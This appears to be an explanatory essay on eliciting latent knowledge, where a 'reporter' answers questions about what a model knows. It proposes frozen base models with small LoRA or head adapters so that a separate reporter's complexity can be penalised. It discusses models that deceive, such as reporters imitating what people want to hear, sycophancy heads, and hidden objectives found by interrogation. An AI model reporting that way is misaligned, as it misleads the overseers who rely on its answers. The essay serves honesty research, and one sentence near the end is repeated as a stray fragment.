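# Frozen base models with small adapters as a way to keep an AI's reporter simple

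## The reporter problem and why assistant training makes it harder

In AI safety research, a reporter is the part of an AI system that answers questions about the information the system holds. Researchers want one because a capable network can hold facts that never appear in its ordinary output, and some of those facts would change a person's mind about whether to rely on it. Getting an honest reporter is hard mainly because nobody can check its answers in the cases that matter most. Several proposals try to make the reporter honest by keeping it small or simple, but its size can only be measured if it is separate from the rest of the system. Modern assistants have no separate reporter. Freezing a language model and training only a small added part, called an adapter, would give them one again, though probably with drawbacks.

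Developers build a language model in two stages. First they train a network on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into a chatbot or an agent. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning, where the network learns from example responses, and reinforcement learning, where the network tries out responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

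A base model guesses what text comes next, whether or not that text is true. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives an example. A text predictor asked what happens if you break a mirror may answer that you get seven years of bad luck, because such sentences tend to end that way. Asked whether breaking a mirror really brings bad luck, it may answer that this is just a superstition. The network contains the correct fact, but the wording of the question determines whether it appears in the output. Such facts are usually called latent knowledge, meaning what a model represents and uses internally, whether or not the model outputs it.

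There is decent evidence that language models can represent a correct answer internally while outputting a wrong one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes in its survey of this work that linear probes, very simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, could still recover the correct answers when the output was wrong. But the experimenters already had the correct answers, so they could tell a good probe from a bad one.

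### The SmartVault

The standard example of the case where nobody has the answers comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. It has too many sensors and actuators for a person to operate, so an AI operates it. The AI's core is a predictor, a network that takes in camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions and outputs what the camera will show next. The AI searches over many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would rate highly. People can follow some of these sequences step by step, but most are far too complicated.

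The weakness is that people rate only the footage. In Astral Codex Ten's version, a thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens and walks off with the real one. The footage looks perfect, so a plan that lets this happen scores as well as one that stops the thief. Extra cameras would help somewhat, but ARC did not want to rely on the owners' sensors keeping ahead of the vault's search for plans that look good on them.

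The predictor, however, has to treat the two plans differently internally. To predict correctly that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the theft, it must somewhere have computed that the camera no longer shows the room. The predictor first computes what is going on and then renders a video from those internal states. ARC proposes adding a second head, a small module that reads the same internal states and produces a separate output. This head, called the reporter, takes a question such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and answers it.

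People can't label the difficult scenarios, so they train the reporter on easy ones. ARC suggests letting a weak AI run the vault, so that any attempt at tampering is obvious to anyone watching. It hopes that a reporter that makes no mistakes in these easy scenarios will stay honest in the difficult ones.

Researchers still try versions of this. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tuned language models to admit simple factual errors, starting from a few hundred high-school-level questions. When the researchers then gave a model a hidden objective and interrogated it, it tended to confess, even when the prompt pressured it to conceal the objective. This is encouraging, but the researchers had assigned the objectives themselves and could score every confession, which the owners of the SmartVault cannot do.

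### Two reporters with the same training loss

The test case that Christiano and colleagues use is the easiest place to see what might go wrong. Suppose the predictor works by inference in a Bayes net, a graph of variables linked by probabilities, and people also understand the world through a Bayes net, but with different variables. The predictor's graph might have one variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human graph might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

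One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond's location in the predictor's variables and reports which human category that location falls under. Another, the human simulator, takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and reports what a person who saw them would conclude.

Let z be the predictor's internal state for some scenario, o(z) the part of it that an observer would see, and q a question. The direct translator computes some function T(q, z). The human simulator computes H(q, o(z)), where H is human judgment. A person produces each training label by looking at o(z) and answering q, so every label is H(q, o(z)). The trainers keep only scenarios in which that person is confident and correct, and if the predictor's internal state is accurate, T(q, z) gives the correct answer there as well. The two functions therefore agree on every training example and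 get the same loss. They differ only where o(z) would mislead a careful observer, and the trainers have left those scenarios out because nobody could label them.

| Is the diamond in the room? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can a person label it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | No | No | Yes |
| The thief takes it behind a photo taped to the lens | No | Yes | No |

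This also assumes perfect labels. If the labeller makes a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it while the direct translator is penalized for answering correctly, so label errors push training toward the human simulator. ARC mostly set that issue aside, reasoning that there are several plausible ways to reduce errors and that the tie is a problem even with perfect labels.

ARC considered whether better training data could rule out reporters that merely imitate a human observer. A skilled person would operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then label the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observer checks flaws 12, 90 and 17 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gives the wrong answer and is penalized. But a reporter that imitates an ideally thorough observer,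 who checks all hundred flaws, gives the right answer, and it would still miss an attack based on some property of transistors that no human understands. Giving the labellers AI assistants would let them detect more attacks, but some would still be beyond them. ARC concluded that data alone would not be enough in the worst case.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) extends the distinction beyond the vault example, applying the same two terms to today's language models. Training may have fitted these models' outputs to what an evaluator can currently observe.

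### Why ARC turned to the reporter's structure

When two solutions fit the data equally well, the standard tool in machine learning is a regularizer, a penalty added to the training loss to favour one of them. Training then minimizes

answer loss + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts (0.1 in ARC's pseudocode). If the direct translator and the human simulator tie on answer loss, the penalty decides between them. It can't do so by looking at their answers to the training questions, since those are the same. It has to look at how each reporter arrives at them: how many weights it needs, how long it runs, which of the predictor's internal states it reads.

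A penalty on the reporter's size can be expected to favour honesty, because the predictor has already worked out where the diamond is. The direct translator only has to convert that result, whereas the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues did not find a penalty that works in every case. For a large enough predictor, for instance, translating could require a larger reporter than imitating a person would. But they thought such penalties make the bad reporter's task harder and reduce the range of situations in which training favours it.

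All of this relies on keeping the predictor's weights separate from the reporter's. In the pseudocode, the predictor has weights θ and the reporter has weights θ_reporter. The complexity penalty applies only to θ_reporter, so it doesn't penalize the predictor for having a rich understanding of the world.

### What changes when the whole model becomes an assistant

A chatbot has no separate head for honest answers. It uses the same weights to answer questions about what is going on as it does to write code and draft emails. ARC's problem still applies, and a footnote in the 2021 report extends it almost verbatim to any system that acquires knowledge through gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting weights to reduce a loss.

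An essay from the same line of work, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, describes something much closer to an assistant. Its AI trains on both a task, such as making money for its owner, and questions about the world, such as why Alice just wired $1,000 into the owner's account. If the AI bought a stock because it predicts a merger, the owner wants to hear about the merger. Training again uses only questions that people can answer reliably, and again two policies fit the answers. One reports what the AI has worked out, and the other gives whatever answer scores well. The essay adds a reason to worry about the second policy. An AI that already has to predict people for its task can reuse that machinery to predict what they would like to hear, while translating its own internal states into plain language may require machinery it doesn't have yet.

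Now suppose the developers use full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, to turn the base model θ₀ into the assistant θ₁. Which part of θ₁ is the reporter?

If the whole network counts as the reporter, a penalty on its size also penalizes all the knowledge stored in it. The reporter could instead be defined as the change in weights, θ₁ − θ₀. For a model with eight billion weights, that change is up to eight billion numbers, and it mixes the way the model answers questions about its own knowledge with everything else post-training changed, such as tone, formatting, coding habits and refusals. Penalizing the total size of the change would have some effect, but that size wouldn't measure the reporter.

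The other problem is that training also changes the predictor. For example, training could make the middle of the network compute what the user would like to hear, so that the last few layers have almost nothing to do except read out the result. Anyone who measured only those layers would find a very simple reporter, because the complicated part would now sit in what used to be the predictor. An appendix to ARC's report discusses this kind of sharing and calls reuse of the predictor's model of people "almost inevitable" when the predictor and reporter are trained together.

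Assistant training seems to change a model's internal handling of simple facts very little. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. To find where each version stores a fact, they copied internal states from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and recorded which copies moved the verdict toward "true". The resulting maps for the two versions had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. A truth probe trained on the base model also worked on the tuned one, with accuracy within four percentage points of a probe trained on the tuned model itself.

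Post-training changed other things considerably more. Internal states copied from the tuned model back into the base model often failed to transfer the fact, which suggests that post-training had built new representations alongside the old ones. Refusal changed most clearly. When Du and colleagues erased the tuned model's own refusal direction, its refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 1%, but erasing the direction they had found in the base model left refusals at 95%.

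A more worrying case comes from *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which studied questions that a model answers correctly until the user states a wrong opinion, and then switches its answer. The switch was largely caused by a small set of attention heads, which are internal components that move information between words and are unrelated to the added heads described above. These attention heads carry the user's opinion forward before the network retrieves an answer. They already exist in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training left answer retrieval essentially unchanged but roughly doubled the effect of these heads, from 0.051 to 0.116, on a scale where 1 would account for the whole switch.

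A human simulator would do more than this, because it would have to infer a person's beliefs from what that person can see, whereas here the user states them. But it would need this sort of channel for what a person believes, and post-training strengthened the channel inside the predictor, where a complexity penalty on a separate reporter would not have applied to it.

### The proposal

The proposal is to restore the boundary between predictor and reporter by freezing the base model after text-prediction training and confining later training to a small adapter. The adapter can be an added head, a few layers, or a low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a compact correction to the frozen weight matrices. The base model is then the predictor, which later training can't change, and the adapter is the reporter. Developers can measure the reporter's size by its description length, the number of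 bits needed to specify the adapter to someone who already has the base model. They can also apply penalties written for θ_reporter again, because the adapter's parameters are separate from the base model's.

Whether this is worth doing depends on three questions.

1. What does it cost? Developers use full fine-tuning for a reason, and an assistant that can learn only through a small adapter may be a worse assistant.
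2. What does the penalty favour? Freezing the base model also freezes everything it has learned about people from reading their writing. The simplest adapter might be a direct translator, or it might be a short pointer to the base model's existing picture of what a person would say.
3. Can training bypass it? A small adapter may still have room to store answers or rules of thumb of its own, and an adapter that gets through training on those could be simple, cheap and separate without reporting anything the base model knows.

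## Which weights are trained: heads, selected layers and low-rank adapters

The answers to all three questions depend on where the trained weights sit. A head that only reads a frozen network's states after they are computed can't change them, but an adapter inside the network can, even though every original weight keeps its value. So freezing the weights doesn't guarantee that the base model computes what it would have computed without the adapter.

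Llama 3.1 8B makes a convenient example. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, which passes through 32 layers. In each layer an attention part moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, usually called the MLP, processes each token separately. Let h₀ be the vectors that enter the first layer, and f₁ to f₃₂ the computations in the layers. Then

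h₁ = f₁(h₀), h₂ = f₂(h₁), and so on up to h₃₂.

An output matrix converts h₃₂ into a score for every possible next token. A reporter has to work from the internal states, the vectors h₁ to h₃₂.

### A head on frozen states

A linear head is about as small as a reporter can get. It multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in one state by a trained weight, sums the results and adds a constant:

c = w · h₃₂ + b

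*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) tested a stripped-down version of its method that trained only a head with 4,097 parameters. The head read the last-layer state of a question's final token and estimated, before the model answered, how likely the answer was to be correct.

The head's w and b don't feed back into the network, so the base model computes the same h₁ to h₃₂ with or without the head. The boundary between predictor and reporter is exactly where it is in ARC's pseudocode. This depends on freezing, because a separate head does very little to preserve that computation if training also adjusts the layers it reads from.

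A single output can answer only one fixed question, whereas ARC's reporter has to accept any question. The frozen model can process the question instead. In *Activated LoRA*, Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a question, then appended the question of whether the answer was correct and had the model generate one more token. They saved the last-layer state for that token and trained a three-layer network to turn it into a probability, leaving the language processing to the frozen model.

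Larger heads can produce whole sentences. In ladder side-tuning, which *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) describes, a small transformer called the side network runs alongside the frozen one. Each layer of the side network takes as input a weighted average of the side network's own state and a compressed copy of the frozen network's state at the corresponding layer. Information flows only from the frozen network to the side network, so the side network can read many layers without altering any of them.

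Such a head is no longer tiny. Compressing a 4,096-wide state to a width of 512 takes 2.1 million trained weights, so reading 16 of Llama's layers this way would take 33.6 million for the compression alone. The original method initializes the side network with a pruned copy of the large network's weights, so the reporter would start as a small language model, presumably with some of what the large one had learned about people. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025) doesn't copy those weights, which seems better if the aim is a simple reporter. But it adds the side network's output to the frozen network's, and a reporter would need to keep the two separate so that its answer isn't mixed with the base model's prediction of what text comes next.

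Ni and colleagues got better results when they trained low-rank adapters in every linear layer along with the head than when they trained the head alone. They attribute the difference to the head's limited interaction with the model's internal states. This limitation is the main argument for putting trained weights inside the network.

### Training some of the layers

Developers can also train a few layers in full and freeze the rest. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes the general form, in which developers choose a subset of layers and minimize the training loss over their weights, keeping all other layers at their pretrained values.

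If only the last two layers are trained, the network still computes h₁ to h₃₀ as before, and the trained layers act as a very large head on h₃₀. They replace the base model's original layers for that run, though developers can keep a copy of the originals. The last layers may be a reasonable place for a translator. *LinguaMap* (2026) typically trains only the last few layers to keep a model answering in the right language, because language-specific generation emerges there. If late layers deal mostly with how to express a result, a reporter could replace them without losing much of what the model has computed.

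Training an early layer has the opposite effect. With only the first layer trained, the network computes

f₃₂(… f₂(f₁′(h₀)) …)

where f₁′ is the trained layer. The other 31 layers keep their weights, but all of them now receive altered input, so the base model's original states appear nowhere after h₀. *Surgical Fine-Tuning* found that training a small block of neighbouring layers, sometimes early ones, can beat full fine-tuning when the data shift. That is useful for adapting a model to new data, but for a reporter an early layer is close to the worst choice.

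Training only selected layers can still mean training a large share of the model's weights. *LLaMAX2* (2025) got its best translations by training the bottom four layers and the top fifteen. In a model with Llama 3.1 8B's dimensions, nineteen layers hold 4.1 billion weights, about half the total.

### Low-rank adapters

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much cheaper way to change weights throughout a network. LoRA leaves each weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

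W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W takes an input of width k and produces an output of width d, then A has r rows of length k and B has r columns of length d, where r is the rank. For an input x, each row of A computes one weighted sum of the numbers in x. Each sum scales one column of B, and LoRA adds the scaled columns to W's output. At rank 1, the update computes a single weighted sum of the input and uses it to shift the output along a single direction, whereas a linear head only computes the weighted sum.

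The constant α sets the strength of the update. With the common choice of α = 32, rank 16 gives a multiplier of 2. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the adapted network begins as an exact copy of the frozen one. Developers can later merge BA into W to make the model run faster, and subtract it to recover W. Keeping A and B as separate files makes the reporter easier to inspect, because merged weights don't show which part came from the adapter.

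Developers also choose which matrices to adapt. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and froze the MLPs, mostly for simplicity. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, note that later methods treat placement as an open question. Placement affects learning quite a lot. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared placements on Llama 3.1 8B and found that adapting only the attention matrices at rank 256 worked worse than adapting only the MLPs at rank 128, although the two adapters were about the same size.

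Reporter adapters are usually applied to all layers and weight matrices. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an adapter that makes fine-tuned models describe behaviours they have learned. According to *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), this adapter had rank 16 and α = 32 in all layers. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) used the same rank and α on all seven weight matrices in the layers. There is some reason for caution about adapting the MLPs, though, because Li and colleagues mention the common conjecture that MLPs store factual knowledge. If they do, an adapter there might add facts that the base model lacks.

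### Counting the trained numbers

A full matrix with input width k and output width d has k × d weights, while a rank-r update has (k + d) × r. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives most of the widths for Llama 3.1 8B. The key and value matrices are narrower than the others because the model has only 8 key and value heads. A configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists 128 numbers per head, so the output width of these matrices is 8 × 128 = 1,024.

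| Matrix in each layer | Input → output width | Full weights | Rank-1 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 → 4,096 | 16.8 million | 8,192 |
| Key | 4,096 → 1,024 | 4.2 million | 5,120 |
| Value | 4,096 → 1,024 | 4.2 million | 5,120 |
| Attention output | 4,096 → 4,096 | 16.8 million | 8,192 |
| MLP gate | 4,096 → 14,336 | 58.7 million | 18,432 |
| MLP up | 4,096 → 14,336 | 58.7 million | 18,432 |
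| MLP down | 14,336 → 4,096 | 58.7 million | 18,432 |
| **One layer** | | **218.1 million** | **81,920** |

Across 32 layers, a rank-1 adapter has 2,621,440 trained parameters and a rank-16 adapter has 41,943,040. Thinking Machines gives 3 million for rank 1. Its published totals would fit if it also adapted the output matrix, which would bring the rank-1 count to 2.75 million.

| What developers train | Trained numbers | Share of the model | States that stay the same for a given text |
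|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 4,097 | 0.00005% | All |
| LoRA, rank 1, all layers | 2.6 million | 0.03% | None after h₀ |
| LoRA, rank 16, query and value only | 6.8 million | 0.08% | None after h₀ |
| LoRA, rank 16, last eight layers | 10.5 million | 0.13% | h₁ to h₂₄ |
| LoRA, rank 16, all layers | 41.9 million | 0.52% | None after h₀ |
| Last two layers in full | 436 million | 5.4% | h₁ to h₃₀ |
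| Everything | 8.03 billion | 100% | None after h₀ |

The number of trained weights is almost unrelated to how many of the base model's states stay the same. Rank-1 adapters in every layer have over 150 times fewer weights than two fully trained layers, but they can change every state in the network, whereas training the two layers leaves the states in the first thirty layers unchanged.

Rank 16 is also small compared with a width of 4,096, but the adapter changes 224 matrices, so it contains 3,584 pairs of directions, each with one to read and one to write. It has exactly as many trained numbers as the four attention matrices of one full layer. The same recipe applied to the 70B version of Llama 3 would have 207 million trained numbers.

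*Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys several ways to reduce the number of trained weights in an adapter. One of them, LoRA-FA, leaves matrix A at its random starting values and trains only matrix B. On Llama 3.1 8B, that would cut the trained weights in a rank-16 adapter from 41.9 million to 22.0 million.

### How an adapter alters the states it should report

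Suppose an adapter changes the output of layer 5 by δ. Layer 6 keeps its original weights but now computes f₆(h₅ + δ) instead of f₆(h₅). The difference carries on through the network, and by layer 20 the state is h₂₀′ rather than the h₂₀ the base model would have produced for the same text.

Suppose that, in the SmartVault example, h₂₀ represents the fact that the camera is showing a photograph. A direct translator should find and report that fact. But the rest of the adapted network receives only h₂₀′, and the early change may have made the fact easier to find, weakened it, or removed it. Training doesn't reliably discourage removal, because the labelled scenarios include no case where such a photograph would fool a careful observer.

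A low-rank adapter is still an improvement on full fine-tuning. A and B contain every change to the network, so a penalty on their size also covers whatever the adapter does in the early layers. Developers can also run the same text with the adapter off and compare h₂₀ with h₂₀′. But they lose the assurance a head gives that the answer came from states the predictor actually produced.

Confining LoRA to the later layers restores part of that assurance and needn't hurt performance much. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) adapted only a subset of layers and cut the number of trained parameters by up to half, with small drops or even gains in performance. However, a reporter restricted this way might miss things. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors* considered a layer mismatch as a possible reason that an introspection adapter failed to report some behaviours. The fine-tuning that created those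 behaviours had skipped layers 31 to 39, and the adapter might have been reading mainly those layers. The researchers ran controls that restored only the missing layers.

### Switching the adapter on only for the question

An adapter can be switched on only when it is needed. *Split Personality Training* describes an "honest persona" trained as a LoRA adapter that stays off while the main model answers, so it can't influence the answer. The researchers then switched it on and added a prompt asking for a review of that answer.

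As a language model processes text, each attention layer saves a key vector and a value vector for each token in the KV cache, and later tokens use these vectors to retrieve information from that token. When the adapter is switched on, the unadapted model has already built a cache for the earlier part of the conversation, and what the adapter reads depends on those stored vectors.

An ordinary LoRA adapter can't properly use that cache, because its own key and value matrices would have produced different vectors. The model has to run the conversation through every layer again with the adapter on, so the reporter works from states that differ somewhat from those that produced the original answer.

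Activated LoRA avoids this by using W for every token before a chosen switch point and W + BA, with the scaling folded in, from that point onward. Greenewald and colleagues prove that all internal states before the switch are then identical to those of the unadapted model. In layer 1, the earlier tokens have the same inputs and weights as in the unadapted model, and each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so nothing from the switch onward can affect them. Their outputs are therefore the same, which gives them the same inputs in layer 2, and so on through the remaining layers.

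If the adapter is switched on after the scenario but before the question, it has to work from what the frozen model computed about the scenario without seeing the question. This is the most similar LoRA can be to a head. The adapter still changes the states of the question and answer tokens, and some knowledge may appear only in those states. For example, the cache may not contain a general fact about mirrors if nothing in the conversation has required it, so the network would have to retrieve that fact with the adapter on.

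Reusing the cache also saves a lot of computing. With T cached tokens and a short question, the work for the first new token grows in proportion to T instead of T². In Greenewald and colleagues' timing tests on small models, most adapters ran more than 20 times faster on the longest prompts.

The restriction sometimes calls for a higher rank, though rank 32 was enough in most of their experiments. Their explanation is that an ordinary adapter can alter the keys and values of earlier tokens to make information easier for it to use later, while an activated adapter has to find the information in the form the frozen model left it. In ARC's terms, a reporter built with an ordinary adapter can partly change the predictor's activations before reading them. Across seven tasks and four models, average accuracy with ordinary LoRA was only 0.6 percentage points higher, well within the noise, but on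 single tasks the activated version ranged from 37 points better than ordinary LoRA to 51 points worse.

*Split Personality Training* compared a masked and an unmasked adapter. The masked version keeps the adapter off for all earlier tokens and reuses their cache, so the reporter reads the original states. The unmasked version recomputes those tokens with the adapter on, which alters the states the reporter reads, and it was more accurate in the main test.

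A third option is to let an ordinary adapter use the old cache even though it wasn't trained to. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (2026) found that this made a math adapter perform worse, but a question-answering adapter that was weak at its task seemed to do better when the base model encoded the question. The tests were small, and the difference between the two adapters could be due to chance.

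*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) built this kind of cache sharing into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, so that the unadapted model and its activated adapters can use each other's stored states for text before the switch. But a proof about the equations doesn't show that a particular program implements them correctly. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse* tried to confirm the equality in its own setup, but the result was inconclusive because its test never triggered the switch that operates during generation. A developer relying on this guarantee should probably test it directly.

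### The adapter as assistant, or as a dedicated reporter

Papers on adapters often say that the "base model" stays frozen, but in the LoRA literature the phrase usually means whatever model the adapter is added to. Shenoy and colleagues use it for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and Greenewald and colleagues use it for models such as Granite 3.2 8B Instruct. Both models had already been trained as assistants, so neither is a base model in the sense that matters for the proposal.

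"A frozen base model with a small adapter" can describe two quite different arrangements. In one, developers freeze a true base model and put all post-training into the adapter, so the adapter turns the model into an assistant. In the other, they freeze a finished model, which may already be an assistant, and train an adapter only to answer questions about that model.

Confining post-training to an adapter that serves as the assistant supports the claim that post-training can't rewrite the predictor. For example, if post-training strengthened the attention heads behind sycophantic answers, that change would have to come from the adapter, where it could be penalized, though the heads would remain in the frozen base model.

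The adapter's description length is at best an upper bound on the complexity of the reporter, the part that answers honestly or dishonestly, because the adapter also holds everything else the assistant learned in post-training. A penalty strong enough to simplify the reporter would constrain the rest too. Post-training might also add knowledge that the base model lacked. If reinforcement learning taught the assistant a new way to run the vault, that knowledge would be in the adapter, and a reporter that faithfully translated the base model's states could leave it out.

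An adapter that is always on also has a practical drawback, because it produces its own cache and each new version makes the stored states out of date. *LiveLoRA* (2026) proposes a way to carry a running conversation over from one adapter version to the next.

A dedicated reporter supports the claims about measurement much better. The adapter is used only for reporting, so developers can penalize its size without affecting the assistant, which runs with the adapter off. *Split Personality Training* calls this a "zero alignment tax". Ni and colleagues froze their models for the same reason, to keep honesty training from harming performance on the questions themselves.

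A frozen model that has been post-trained is no longer a pure text predictor. If post-training has taught it to work out what users want to hear, the reporter can use that ability with almost no increase in its complexity penalty, because the penalty doesn't cover the frozen weights. But a hidden objective acquired in post-training is also in the frozen weights, where a dedicated reporter has at least a chance of finding it. This is an advantage for auditing an existing assistant, which is what Shenoy and colleagues wanted to do.

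Their design also suggests how to combine the two. They fine-tuned many copies of one model, each with its own behaviour adapter Δᵢ, and then froze those adapters and trained a single reporter adapter A across all the copies. In any one copy, the weights are

W + Δᵢ + A

where only A changes during reporter training. If W came from a true base model and Δ held all of its assistant training, developers could measure the two adapters separately, put a light penalty on Δ and a heavy one on A, and switch A on only for questions.

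However, Shenoy and colleagues, Ni and colleagues, Greenewald and colleagues, and *Split Personality Training* all started from instruction-tuned models, so their results are evidence about dedicated reporters added to finished assistants. The evidence on doing post-training itself in an adapter comes from other work, such as Thinking Machines' reinforcement learning experiments on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Those experiments measured how well the model learned mathematics, not whether it reported honestly.

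## Penalties that can be applied to a separate reporter

A separate reporter has its own weights, so developers can choose what to penalize it for. Christiano and colleagues mainly considered penalizing the reporter's complexity, its computation time, its use of results that the predictor computes late, and its ability to work with many different predictors. They found a counterexample to each penalty. They wanted a method that would work for any predictor, so they rejected a penalty if they could conceive of one case where it failed, even if it might do well on most real networks.

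How much freezing the base model helps depends heavily on which of these penalties is used and on whether the reporter is a head or an adapter inside the network.

| Penalty on | Head that branches off a frozen layer | LoRA adapter in every layer |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Easy to compute | Easy to compute |
| Computation time | Easy to compute | The same for every adapter, so it has no effect |
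| Use of late results | Easy to compute | The same for every adapter, so it has no effect |
| Working with many predictors | Requires training altered copies of the base model | Requires training altered copies of the base model |

### Complexity

A penalty on complexity should favour the direct translator, which only needs a way to find each human concept in the predictor's internal states, not a model of how people reason.

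The pseudocode measures complexity by the squared norm of the reporter's parameters, which means squaring every weight in θ_reporter and adding up the results. For a linear head this is

w₁² + w₂² + … + w₄₀₉₆² + b²

and for a LoRA adapter it is ‖A‖² + ‖B‖², summed over all the adapted matrices. The frozen weights don't appear in either sum. Christiano and colleagues use the norm as a stand-in for complexity in general and warn that it needs care. LoRA shows why. Multiplying A by 10 and dividing B by 10 leaves the product BA unchanged, and therefore every answer too. But if both matrices started with a squared norm of 1, the penalty rises from 2 to about 100.

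Another suggestion is to give each reporter a narrower job. A reporter that answers only "Is the diamond in the room?" has to translate just a few concepts, while imitating a person's answer to that question may still require modeling how the person reasons about cameras, thieves and vaults. A frozen base model suits this idea well because developers could save its states once and train thousands of linear heads on them, one for each question. If they came to trust one head, they could require a general reporter to agree with it.

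### When translating is more complex than imitating

In the main counterexample, the predictor grows but the human simulator doesn't have to. The simulator contains a model of a person, a procedure for reasoning with that model, and a way to extract the footage. The translator connects the predictor's variables to human concepts, so it has to contain more the more those variables differ from the concepts.

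Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, the translator only has to pick out the ones shaped like people. If it represents molecules, the translator also has to specify which arrangements of molecules make up a body. Atoms would add another step, and the fields of fundamental physics another. The human simulator stays the same size because a person watching the footage counts heads the same way in every case. At some point the translator becomes larger than the human simulator, and the penalty then favours the human simulator.

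Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't very realistic, but they also give a precise version. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor simulates individual cells. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain those numbers with a short list of objects. One of these objects, D, has five cells and moves diagonally.

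To report whether there is a D at some location, the translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up a D. The human simulator needs only the rules people use, such as how a D moves and how often other objects emit one. As the objects get larger, the translator's complexity grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the human simulator's grows more slowly. For example, a pattern of five million cells takes five million bits to write out cell by cell, but the rule that it moves diagonally is no longer than before. Running time grows in the same way if people's observations become coarser as the objects get larger, because the translator has to compare every cell.

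Let T(n) be the complexity of a translator for a predictor of size n, and H the complexity of the human simulator. The penalty favours honesty only while

T(n) < H

If the translator's size T(n) is a fixed share a of the predictor's size n, the translator is smaller than the human simulator, whose size is H, only while n is below H/a. For example, if the translator is 0.1% of the predictor's size and the human simulator has 100 million weights, the two are equal in size when the predictor has 100 billion weights. Both figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but a penalty that works on a small model could stop working on a larger one even if the method stays the same.

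Freezing does not help with this, because the distance between the base model's concepts and ours exists before anyone trains an adapter. Freezing may even make the switch happen earlier, because an adapter can reuse what the base model has learned about people, which reduces H.

### How large a translator has to be

Researchers disagree about how fast T(n) has to grow. The argument for a limit assumes that a predictor knows only the facts it uses to reduce its loss. Its own computation then already includes the work of establishing those facts, so a reporter that recovers them shouldn't need much more computation than the predictor, plus an amount that depends on the human model. It might need only 0.1% as much. Such a reporter would still grow without limit as predictors grew, so the penalty could still favor the wrong reporter, but training it alongside the predictor needn't take much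 more computation than training the predictor alone.

This would be practical in a transformer. A transformer uses each weight in roughly one multiplication per token, so 0.1% of the computation in Llama 3.1 8B corresponds to about 8 million weights, or a rank-3 adapter in every layer.

Critics reply that the answer people want may not be among the facts the predictor has used. A predictor could represent where the diamond is and where the walls are without computing whether the diamond is inside the vault. The reporter would then have to take that step itself, and a question could require any number of steps. The definition of knowledge may also exclude the very events the owner is asking about. Once a screen covers the lens, events behind it may stop affecting the predicted footage, so a predictor trained only on footage might not count as knowing about them.

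The critics seem right about a reporter that must answer every possible question. A vault owner with only a few questions has less to worry about, because each question adds only a finite amount of work, and checking whether a point lies within four walls takes little computation.

, since each question adds only a finite amount of work, and checking whether a point lies within four walls is cheap.

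The proposed limit is also about computation, while a complexity penalty measures the length of the reporter's description. These differ in the Game of Life, where the rules fit in three lines. A dictionary of enormous cell patterns could therefore be longer than the predictor, even though the predictor must also include a description of likely starting states.

A second disagreement is about whether H stays fixed. The human simulator that worries ARC imitates a person who has had as much help from AI assistants as the training budget allows. A larger budget means a better-informed person, who should be harder to imitate. However, the complexity of human understanding may be limited, and if the assistants share weights with the predictor, imitating the people they help may add little complexity. None of these arguments gives a figure for an actual model.

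In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* groups most of the 197 entries into families and gives counterexamples to them. In one family, developers train a series of gradually more capable predictors, each with a reporter, and penalize only the difference between one reporter and the next, rather than the whole translator at once. For a simple enough predictor, translating may be the easiest way to answer. Switching to imitation later would require adding a whole model of a person, so if the steps are small, updating the translator should always incur a smaller penalty.

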